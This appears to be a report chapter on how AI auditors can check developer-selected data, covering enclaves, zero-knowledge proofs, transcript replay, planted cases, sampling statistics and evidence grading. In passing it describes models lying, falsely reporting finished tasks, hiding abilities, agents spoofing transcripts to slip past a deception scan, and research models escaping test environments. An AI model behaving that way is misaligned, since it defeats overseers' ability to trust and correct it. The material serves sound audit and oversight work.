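A secure enclave is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read what happens inside. In outline, the developer and the auditor first agree on a test program that returns only certain results. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the program's hash. Both sides check that the hash matches the program they agreed on. After this check, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. The program runs the test and returns the agreed results, and neither side sees the other's material.

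OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The trial tested the method without secret material, using the small, public GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and public biology questions in place of the institute's confidential ones.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge ran standard benchmarks on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. Their design also lets a customer check later that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit, something usually only the developer knows. The prototype ran on CPUs instead of GPUs, so it was much slower than a normal test.

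Newer GPUs can work as enclaves themselves, with little loss of speed. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 with models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that typical queries ran less than 7% slower. Speed is no longer the main objection to enclaves, though the most capable models are bigger and run across many GPUs, which makes the setup harder.

A bigger problem is that both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose keys sign the attestations, and anyone who can physically touch the machine. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory, to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves. The researchers could then use the keys to forge attestations. A developer that hosts the enclave in its own data centre could in principle do the same, so a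 neutral data centre is safer for the auditor, though the developer may see that as a greater risk to its weights.

The agreed program's output can also cause problems. A score alone gives the auditor too little information, but full transcripts or activations may reveal more about the model than the developer wants. One compromise is to return the score for every question and the full text for a small random sample.

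#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. It relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. For example, a developer can commit to its model's weights, run a test, and prove that a model with those weights produced the reported score.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Daniel Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind, called ZkAudit. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and its weights, along with a proof that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then ask about the data or the model, such as whether a certain copyrighted work is in the training set, and the developer returns the answer with another proof. An auditor could use this to fill in the last field of the provenance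 record, on whether the model had trained on the test data, without having to trust the developer's word.

So far, this works only for small models. ZkAudit handled simple recommender systems and image classifiers. Proving that a model gave a certain output is easier than proving how it was trained. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues proved outputs from language models with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per proof. At 15 minutes per proof, a test with 1,000 prompts would take more than ten days if the proofs ran one after another. Faster methods will probably appear, but an auditor planning a six-week visit can't count on them.

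Zero-knowledge proofs can still be unreliable if the software that creates or checks them has serious errors. Someone also has to confirm that the committed weights belong to the model that customers use, perhaps by demanding proofs for a few ordinary customer queries. In ZkAudit, the model's architecture is public, though its weights are secret.

Enclaves and proofs cannot establish that a dataset was chosen fairly. A developer could prove that its model scored 99% on a committed set of 1,000 transcripts that it had picked because the model did well on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research that would make their two highest levels of assurance feasible. Better proofs would help make those levels feasible, but the auditor would still have to supply the test data, or draw it at random from an index that the developer committed to before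 anyone knew what the audit would examine.

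## Checking data that the developer selected

Often the developer has already picked the transcripts or prompts, so the auditor can neither supply the test data nor draw it from a committed index. The auditor then has to find out how much to trust the developer's selection. Five checks help, and they work best in this order because a failure in an early one can make the later ones pointless.

| Check | Question | What it misses |
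|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Are records missing? | Activity that no log recorded |
| Replay | Did this model produce these outputs? | Prompts that the developer left out |
| Known cases | Would the audit notice a bad case? | Kinds of bad case that nobody planted |
| Comparison | Does the developer's selection differ from a random one? | Small differences, and features nobody compared |
| Upper bound | How common could bad cases still be? | Anything outside the pool the sample came from |

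### Counting the records

Running a model uses computing power that somebody pays for, so the billing system and the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips keep their own counts. Suppose a developer hands over what it describes as all of August's coding-agent sessions, and the auditor compares them with the billing log:

| | Sessions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Billing log | 41,000 | 8.2 billion |
| Supplied transcripts | 40,000 | 7.2 billion |
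| Missing | 1,000 (2.4%) | 1.0 billion (12%) |

Only 2.4% of the sessions are missing, but they averaged a million tokens each, compared with 180,000 for the others. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as an export tool that fails on very large files. Still, an agent has more opportunity to do something unusual in a very long session, so the auditor should ask for the missing sessions first.

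The same method can estimate the number of test runs. If one run of a test takes about 50 GPU-hours and the scheduler shows 2,000 GPU-hours for that test, there were probably about 40 runs. A developer that supplied data from 12 runs should account for the other 28, which might have been failed starts or debugging.

Totals can match even if someone has replaced bad transcripts with good ones. The auditor should therefore also pick log entries at random and look for their transcripts, as METR's investigators did with the agents' messages. Both logs usually belong to the developer, so an invoice from an outside cloud provider is better evidence.

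### Replaying the transcripts

Next, the auditor checks that the outputs came from the model under audit. The auditor can run the same prompts again, but the outputs often differ even when nobody has changed anything. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the type of chip and the load on the server. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model, set to always choose its most likely next token, gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts.

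Their method makes the outputs comparable by fixing the randomness. A model gives every possible next token a score. Many systems then add random noise to the scores and choose the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can recreate it. For each token in the transcript, the auditor calculates:

gap = (score + noise of the token that the auditor's copy would choose) − (score + noise of the token in the transcript)

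The gap is zero when both copies choose the same token, as they did for over 98% of tokens in the researchers' tests. It is usually small when two tokens have nearly equal scores and rounding changes which one is chosen. The auditor doesn't need to generate any text, because running a finished transcript through the model gives the scores for every position at once. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the transcript.

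In tests on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, about 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a heavily compressed version of the model had generated them. An edited reply should stand out too, since the model would rarely have chosen the substituted words with the same sampling seed. The method doesn't check text that the model only read, such as tool output, so it can't show that a tool returned the output shown in the transcript.

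If the developer didn't save the seeds, the auditor can instead measure the overall probability that the model assigns to the text. For some changes, such as compression, this takes roughly five to ten times as much text as a test that uses the seeds. A developer could also defeat this method by adjusting the temperature of the substitute model.

Comparing activations takes much less text than comparing outputs. Two tokens were enough to detect the compressed model. But a match shows only that the activations belong to the text. The model may not have written that text, because anyone can write a transcript by hand, run it through the model and submit the genuine activations. An auditor checking an interpretability finding should therefore compare both the outputs and the activations.

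Replay also requires a trustworthy copy of the model, which the investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't have. If the developer runs the replay, it could use a different model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system in which the provider records activations and their hashes at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer can later choose a block and recompute it inside a secure enclave.

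*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes another way to verify a model's computations, warns that a provider may refuse to answer after seeing what the auditor wants to check. An audit report should list such refusals separately from passes and proven failures.

Replaying the supplied prompts can reveal that the developer selected among outputs, but not which prompts it left out. Suppose the developer supplies 100 transcripts from 100 prompts, none of them deceptive. The auditor runs each prompt ten times with new seeds and finds deception in 100 of the 1,000 replies. If the supplied transcripts were typical, the chance that all 100 would be free of deception is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The developer may have kept the best of several attempts, or the model or its settings may have changed since.

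### Planting cases with known answers

The auditor also needs to know whether the audit would catch a bad case. The auditor can test this by mixing, for example, 50 transcripts with known deception into the developer's set, without telling the people or models reviewing the set. If the reviewers find 40 of them, they catch about 80% of deception of that kind. METR's first scan for deception missed the transcripts that agents had spoofed, and a few planted examples might have revealed this sooner.

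Planted cases are often more obvious than real ones, so the reader probably catches less than 80% of real deception. The auditor should also plant some harmless lookalikes, because a reader that flags everything would find all 50 deceptive cases.

#### Catching altered answers

Known cases can also show whether a developer changes its answers for an audit. Companies have tailored data to an inspection before. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads the regulators would have found.

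Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for the chance of catching altered answers. An auditor sends n cases to a company's classifier, and the company changes m of the answers. The auditor already knows the correct answers to k of the cases, and q is the chance that the company doesn't recognise one of these as a plant:

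chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

The company may need to change very few answers to hide unfairness. With 400 people in two equal groups, changing two answers can hide one percentage point of it. If q is 0.8, an auditor would catch this about 2% of the time with five planted cases and 18% with 50.

The researchers improve these odds by hiding which cases the auditor checks. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a secret subset, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which answers were retrieved. To pass reliably, a dishonest company has to change answers throughout the large set.

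The researchers calculated the effect for a model trained on data about criminal defendants. To hide half of the racial gap, the company would have to change 156 answers instead of 39. With 50 planted cases, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%. For a model trained on hate speech data, in which one language group was small and the original gap was tiny, the chance of detection stays below 3% even with 50 planted cases. The method also fails if the agreed set doesn't represent the people or situations the system deals with in practice.

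These results apply to classifiers with yes-or-no answers. For a language model, an auditor could use a simpler version: send 5,000 similar prompts and score only 500 of them, chosen in secret. This takes ten times the computing power of sending just the 500, and the developer sees every prompt, but the developer can't focus on the ones that will be scored.

An auditor who doesn't know the correct answers can check for consistency with a second source, even an unreliable one. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) reports simulations in which such a test caught one type of manipulation 80% of the time and another 57%. Activations can also help expose altered answers, as Goyal and colleagues found with swapped responses.

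### Comparing the selection with a random sample

An auditor who can draw even a few hundred transcripts at random from the same pool can test whether the developer's selection is typical. A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference between the two sets at least as large as the one observed.

Suppose 4 of the developer's 424 transcripts contain deception, compared with 17 of the auditor's 424. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If all 848 transcripts were randomly divided into two equal groups, the 21 deceptive ones would split at least this unevenly less than 1% of the time. The same person or model should label all 848 in mixed order, without knowing which sample each came from.

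To choose the sample size, the auditor first decides how small a difference is worth finding. A common formula for the number of items in each sample is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 4% and 1%:

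n = [1.96 × √0.04875 + 0.84 × √0.0483]² / 0.03² ≈ 424

Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 items in each sample. If an auditor has only 424 items in each and finds no significant difference, that doesn't show that the developer's selection is typical.

#### Comparing whole texts

Counting bad cases works only if someone can label them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a test that compares whole texts and needs no labels. They use it to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises, but an auditor can also apply it to two sets of transcripts. It takes four steps:

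1. Choose a measure of how similar two texts are, such as the number of positions at which they have the same token.
2. Add the average similarity between two texts from the first sample to the average between two from the second, then subtract twice the average similarity between texts from different samples. The result is close to zero if both samples come from the same source.
3. Shuffle the texts between the samples and calculate the result again, for example 1,000 times.
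4. Count the share of shuffles that gave a result at least as large as the original. If it is below 5%, conclude that the samples differ.

The measure of similarity determines which differences the test can find. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which introduced this use of the test, notes that some measures can detect any difference given enough samples but may do poorly with few. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools AI agents choose in standard situations. An auditor could also compare lengths, topics or activations, but should pick the features in advance, because one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance.

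The test can also miss a real change. When Cai and colleagues compared smaller models with compressed versions of the same models, the test usually detected the difference little more than 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions' texts apart did no better than guessing.

A statistically significant difference doesn't show why the samples differ. The developer may have hidden bad cases, or it may have drawn its sample from a different month. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove the selection was fair either, since studies have shown that the choice of sample can mislead an audit without being detected.

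### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 randomly drawn transcripts and finds nothing wrong. Some bad cases could still exist. If p is their true rate, the chance that all 1,000 are clean is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

When every transcript is clean, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts, so 3,000 clean ones would lower it to 0.1%. If one of the 1,000 is bad, the bound rises to about 0.5%. It also rises if readers miss some bad cases. If they find none in the 1,000 but their detection rate is 80%, as it was for the planted transcripts, the bound is 0.3% / 0.8, or slightly under 0.4%.

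How the 1,000 transcripts were selected matters much more:

| Selection of the 1,000 clean transcripts | Upper bound on the rate in the full pool |
|---|---|
| At random from the full pool | 0.3% |
| At random, after the developer had removed 2% of the pool | 2.3% |
| By the developer | None |

In the second row, the auditor has to allow for the possibility that every removed transcript was bad:

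2% + (98% × 0.3%) ≈ 2.3%

Reading another 10,000 of the remaining transcripts would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it now comes from the removed 2%. The auditor can reduce it by sampling the removed transcripts. If 300 of them, drawn at random, are all clean, then at most about 1% of the removed transcripts are bad, and they add at most about 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate of bad transcripts, instead of up to 2. The auditor can sample them only after learning that they are missing, so the completeness check comes first.

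The 1,000 clean transcripts in the third row show only that the pool contains at least that many. If the pool has 50,000, the other 49,000 could all be bad. That is very unlikely for most models, but not because of the sample. A developer that picked 10,000 clean transcripts wouldn't provide a bound either.

### Research on audits that resist manipulation

Even a properly drawn sample describes only the model the auditor tested, and a company can change its model afterwards. In *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof when its estimate would stay accurate even if the company switched to another model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They studied classifiers and measured fairness as the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions.

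A random sample gives an accurate estimate but may not be manipulation-proof. Suppose a group has 200 members and the auditor asks about 100 of them. If the company's type of model is flexible enough, the company could later keep those 100 answers and change the other 100, moving the group's rate by up to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang found the best deterministic method for choosing questions, but it takes an impractical amount of computing, so they also developed a faster approximation.

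Flexible models largely remove the benefit of choosing questions cleverly. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's type of model can fit any data, no strategy beats random sampling. The range of fairness gaps that the company could then switch between is:

range = 2 − (share of group 1 that the auditor asked about + share of group 2 that the auditor asked about)

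The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so an audit that leaves a range of 2 gives no protection. If the auditor asks about 10% of each group, the remaining range is 1.8, whichever people the auditor picks. In experiments on three datasets, more flexible types of model were easier to manipulate, although the effect was weaker on one dataset.

Language models are far more flexible than these classifiers, so well-chosen prompts alone probably offer little protection against later changes. It is safer to tie the finding to a committed set of weights and to test the model again after release.

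Newer work also addresses developers' fear that an audit will expose their model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor asks about sets containing one person from each protected group and never sees the model's answer for any individual.

#### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor can also judge whether the answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who compares the company's answers with a labelled dataset and becomes suspicious if too many disagree. It proves that this check fails if the company knows what the auditor expects, as it would with a public benchmark, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and honest.

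Keeping the dataset private helps only partly. In the researchers' experiments, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With up to 5,000 queries, the amount a company could hide fell towards zero in only one of the four cases they show, which involved recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling. On harder tasks, honest models make more mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement, and a company can use that tolerance to hide manipulation. Questions with clear answers are therefore better suited to a reserve set.

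#### Explanations that understate unfairness

Sometimes the developer supplies an explanation instead of data. A bank might explain its complex credit model with a short decision tree that gives nearly the same answers. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) shows that such an explanation can make a model look fairer than it is, even if nobody intended this.

Suppose the complex model approves 20 percentage points more men than women. The tree approves 90% of the people that the complex model approves and 10% of those it rejects, and these figures are the same for men and women. The tree's gap is then:

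20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points

The four points are missing only because the tree copies the complex model imperfectly. The researchers prove that an auditor can't eliminate this kind of understatement as long as the complex model is unfair. A smaller gap in the explanation is therefore not evidence of bad faith.

Their detector checks whether the explanation copies the model differently for each group. How much a company can hide depends on the detector's threshold. For one model with a gap of 21.4 points, a company that knew about the detector could present an explanation with no gap and stay below a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points. A lower threshold would let the company hide less but could also flag honest explanations, so the auditor should first measure how honest explanations of similar models score.

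## Stating what the findings support

The main sentence of the auditor's findings should make clear who controlled the data, because it is often quoted without the methods and many readers will see nothing else.

### Four grades of evidence

| Grade | What the auditor did | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Result reviewed | Read the developer's account of its own test | "The developer reports X. We found no errors in its account, but we did not run the test." |
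| 2. Data re-run | Repeated the test on cases the developer chose | "We also got X on the developer's cases. We don't know how typical they are." |
| 3. Auditor-drawn sample | Drew cases at random from the developer's records | "We estimate X, give or take Y, for the records from these dates." |
| 4. Own data, white-box access | Wrote new cases and computed the activations | "We found X on these kinds of case, which the developer had not seen." |

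An auditor with their own data and only black-box access can use the fourth sentence for claims about the model's outputs but can't make any claims about its internals.

One audit can contain findings at several grades, so each finding needs its own label. If a conclusion depends on several inputs, it should usually get the grade of the weakest one it can't do without. METR (2026) was unusually clear about which evidence its conclusion depended on when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. The report had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If METR had written only that it agreed, readers would have thought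 Anthropic's evidence was stronger than METR did.

### One detector at each grade

Suppose a developer announces that its detector "catches 95% of our model's lies with 1% false positives".

At the first grade, the auditor reads the developer's report and can write, "The developer reports that its detector caught 190 of 200 lies and flagged 1% of honest replies. We did not run the test." This wording replaces the phrase "our model's lies" with the 200 specific lies tested.

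At the second grade, the auditor runs the detector on the same replies and gets the same numbers, but notices while reading the transcripts that the model had been told to lie in all 200 cases. The sentence becomes "The detector caught 190 of 200 instructed lies that the developer selected." The auditor is more confident in the numbers, but the claim is narrower than the one in the announcement.

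At the third grade, the auditor draws 2,000 replies at random from the log of staff coding sessions in August and labels them. The auditor finds 60 lies. The detector caught 39 of them and flagged 58 of the 1,940 honest replies. This supports a claim about actual use: "In staff coding sessions in August, the detector caught about 65% of the lies we found (95% confidence interval 52% to 76%) and flagged 3% of honest replies." The words "we found" are necessary because the auditor may have missed some lies. If the auditor couldn't confirm that the log was complete, they should also write "logged sessions".

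At the fourth grade, the auditor writes new scenarios, runs them on the model and computes the activations. The model lies 50 times in each of three kinds of scenario:

| Kind of lie | Caught by the detector |
|---|---|
| The model lies on instruction | 46 of 50 |
| The model falsely reports that it finished a task | 30 of 50 |
| The model hides an ability | 6 of 50 |

The auditor also collects 100 honest replies that the model gave despite an instruction to lie, and the detector flags 40 of them. The auditor can now write: "The detector caught most instructed lies but few cases of hidden ability. It seems to respond partly to the instruction to lie." The second sentence is an interpretability finding. The developer's 200 transcripts couldn't have supported it because every lie in them came with an instruction to lie.

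The fourth grade isn't better than the third in every respect. The auditor invented the scenarios, so the model may have recognised them as tests, and the results don't show how often the detector works in ordinary use. A report with both kinds of evidence should give both sentences and not average the percentages.

### What the reporting frameworks ask

Three published frameworks help auditors describe their evidence, but none of them requires a statement of who chose the data behind each finding.

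*Audit Cards* provides a checklist that includes prompts for justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. Its questions about the developer's material cover which documents the auditor received, including training data and earlier test results, and whether the developer restricted access to anything. The checklist also covers what the public version leaves out, but it has no question about who selected the test inputs. An auditor who tested only the 200 lies supplied by the developer could answer every question honestly without disclosing their source.

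Evaluation reports often left out even the topics it does cover. The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, from 0 to 2, on how fully they covered each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which includes conflicts of interest and how the auditors were chosen. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, and reporting may have improved since.

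The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence an audit as a whole deserves.

| Level | Evidence the auditor works from | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks of black-box tests, some internal information and written statements from the company | That the company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of gray-box access, interviews, samples of logs and training data, and reruns of some company tests | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
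| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access, detailed logs, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

The levels deal with developer-supplied data more directly than Audit Cards does. An AAL-1 audit can't be expected to detect intentional concealment, while an AAL-2 audit should be able to detect when a company shows only favourable test results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics and to draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without a good reason.

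However, a level applies to the whole audit, while the four grades apply to individual findings. An AAL-2 audit gives more assurance about the company than an AAL-1 audit, but any tests it reruns that the company designed are only second-grade evidence. An AAL-1 auditor may still run private tests that the company has never seen. A report should therefore give the level once and the grade for each finding. Cost will keep many audits at the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2.

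OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) starts by distinguishing claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. For each kind of claim, it lists what to report, such as the tools the model had, the computing budget, and how the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance or find the strongest attack.

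In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising as a lower bound on the model's capability. It also asks evaluators how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals and leaked answers.

The guidance doesn't cover claims about misalignment, which OpenAI says need more work, so it doesn't settle how to report a finding about deception. It also doesn't address who supplied the inputs, although this matters in one of its examples. In that example, the UK institute found a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on the malicious cyber queries it tested, which OpenAI had provided.

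OpenAI's choice of queries hardly weakens the finding that some got through its safeguards, because it had no obvious reason to pick queries that would make the safeguards look bad. If the safeguards had held, the same queries would have been much weaker evidence, since other queries might have got through. An auditor can therefore state an unfavourable result on developer-selected data more firmly than a favourable one, though the exact rate is uncertain in both cases.

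Auditors can fill the gap in all three frameworks by adding a line under each finding that names who chose the data and gives the grade. The provenance record can go in an appendix.

### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

Sometimes an auditor knows more than the report can reveal. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report's reliance on facts it doesn't state, though he doesn't mean it as a criticism and expects to choose another term. His definition covers a report that says only that things look fine, based on private facts, but not one that states a fact readers can't check.

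The main argument for such reports is that without them there may be no outside scrutiny at all. Details of a model's training or security can be valuable to competitors and thieves, and a company will share less if it expects them to be published. Financial auditors also publish an opinion without publishing the company's ledgers. Sometimes the auditor is the one withholding information, and Shlegeris gives tests for dangerous capabilities as an example. Publishing a reserve set of tests would make it useless for the next audit.

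An outsider who has seen the withheld material can at least tell readers whether the omissions matter. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's public reasons for them, and tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

The argument against relying on a private audit is that readers have to trust the auditor's judgement as well as its honesty. In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*), Holz discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. A private audit gives a few more people access to the evidence,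 but everyone else still can't check it.

The terms of an audit can also affect which conclusions reach the public. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers would not have known if a company with bad results had left. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR considers these terms an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which certain reports needed company approval, but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

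Auditors also disagree about what to conclude when a company withholds something from them. If the auditor gives a best guess, a company with a bad record is better off hiding that record. If the auditor assumes the worst, the company can dismiss the result as uninformed. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, gave Google a low security score because it had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. The auditor can partly avoid these problems by writing "we could not assess security because the company declined to share X", which makes the refusal public without presenting a guess as a measurement.

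On balance, an auditor can responsibly publish a conclusion without its evidence, but only if readers can tell how much the conclusion depends on what was withheld. One way is to give two conclusions: "The public evidence alone doesn't show that the detector works in ordinary use. Internal logs that we sampled ourselves but can't publish suggest that it catches about 65% of lies." The report should also say what kind of evidence is missing, who withheld it, and who else has seen it. Brundage and colleagues add that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps.

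If an audit relies entirely on hidden evidence that the developer selected, the report shouldn't draw a reassuring conclusion. Readers can't check the data and the auditor can't say whether it was typical, so the report should state only that the auditor reviewed the developer's material.

### What happened after earlier findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence that companies and governments had acted on outside evaluations. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard.

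Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The other 25 led to a documented response. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but took binding action in only one case.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding, so the study would have missed any fix made without public notice. The study also couldn't include findings that evaluators never published. Still, outsiders usually had no way to tell whether anyone had fixed the problem.

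Casper and colleagues suggest formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in other industries. An auditor can start by wording findings so that someone can test them again. A finding such as "version 2.1 of the detector caught 6 of 50 cases in which the model hid an ability" gives a later auditor a figure to compare with, while "the detector has weaknesses" is too vague to test. The follow-up needs new cases of the same kind, since the developer may have seen the first 50.
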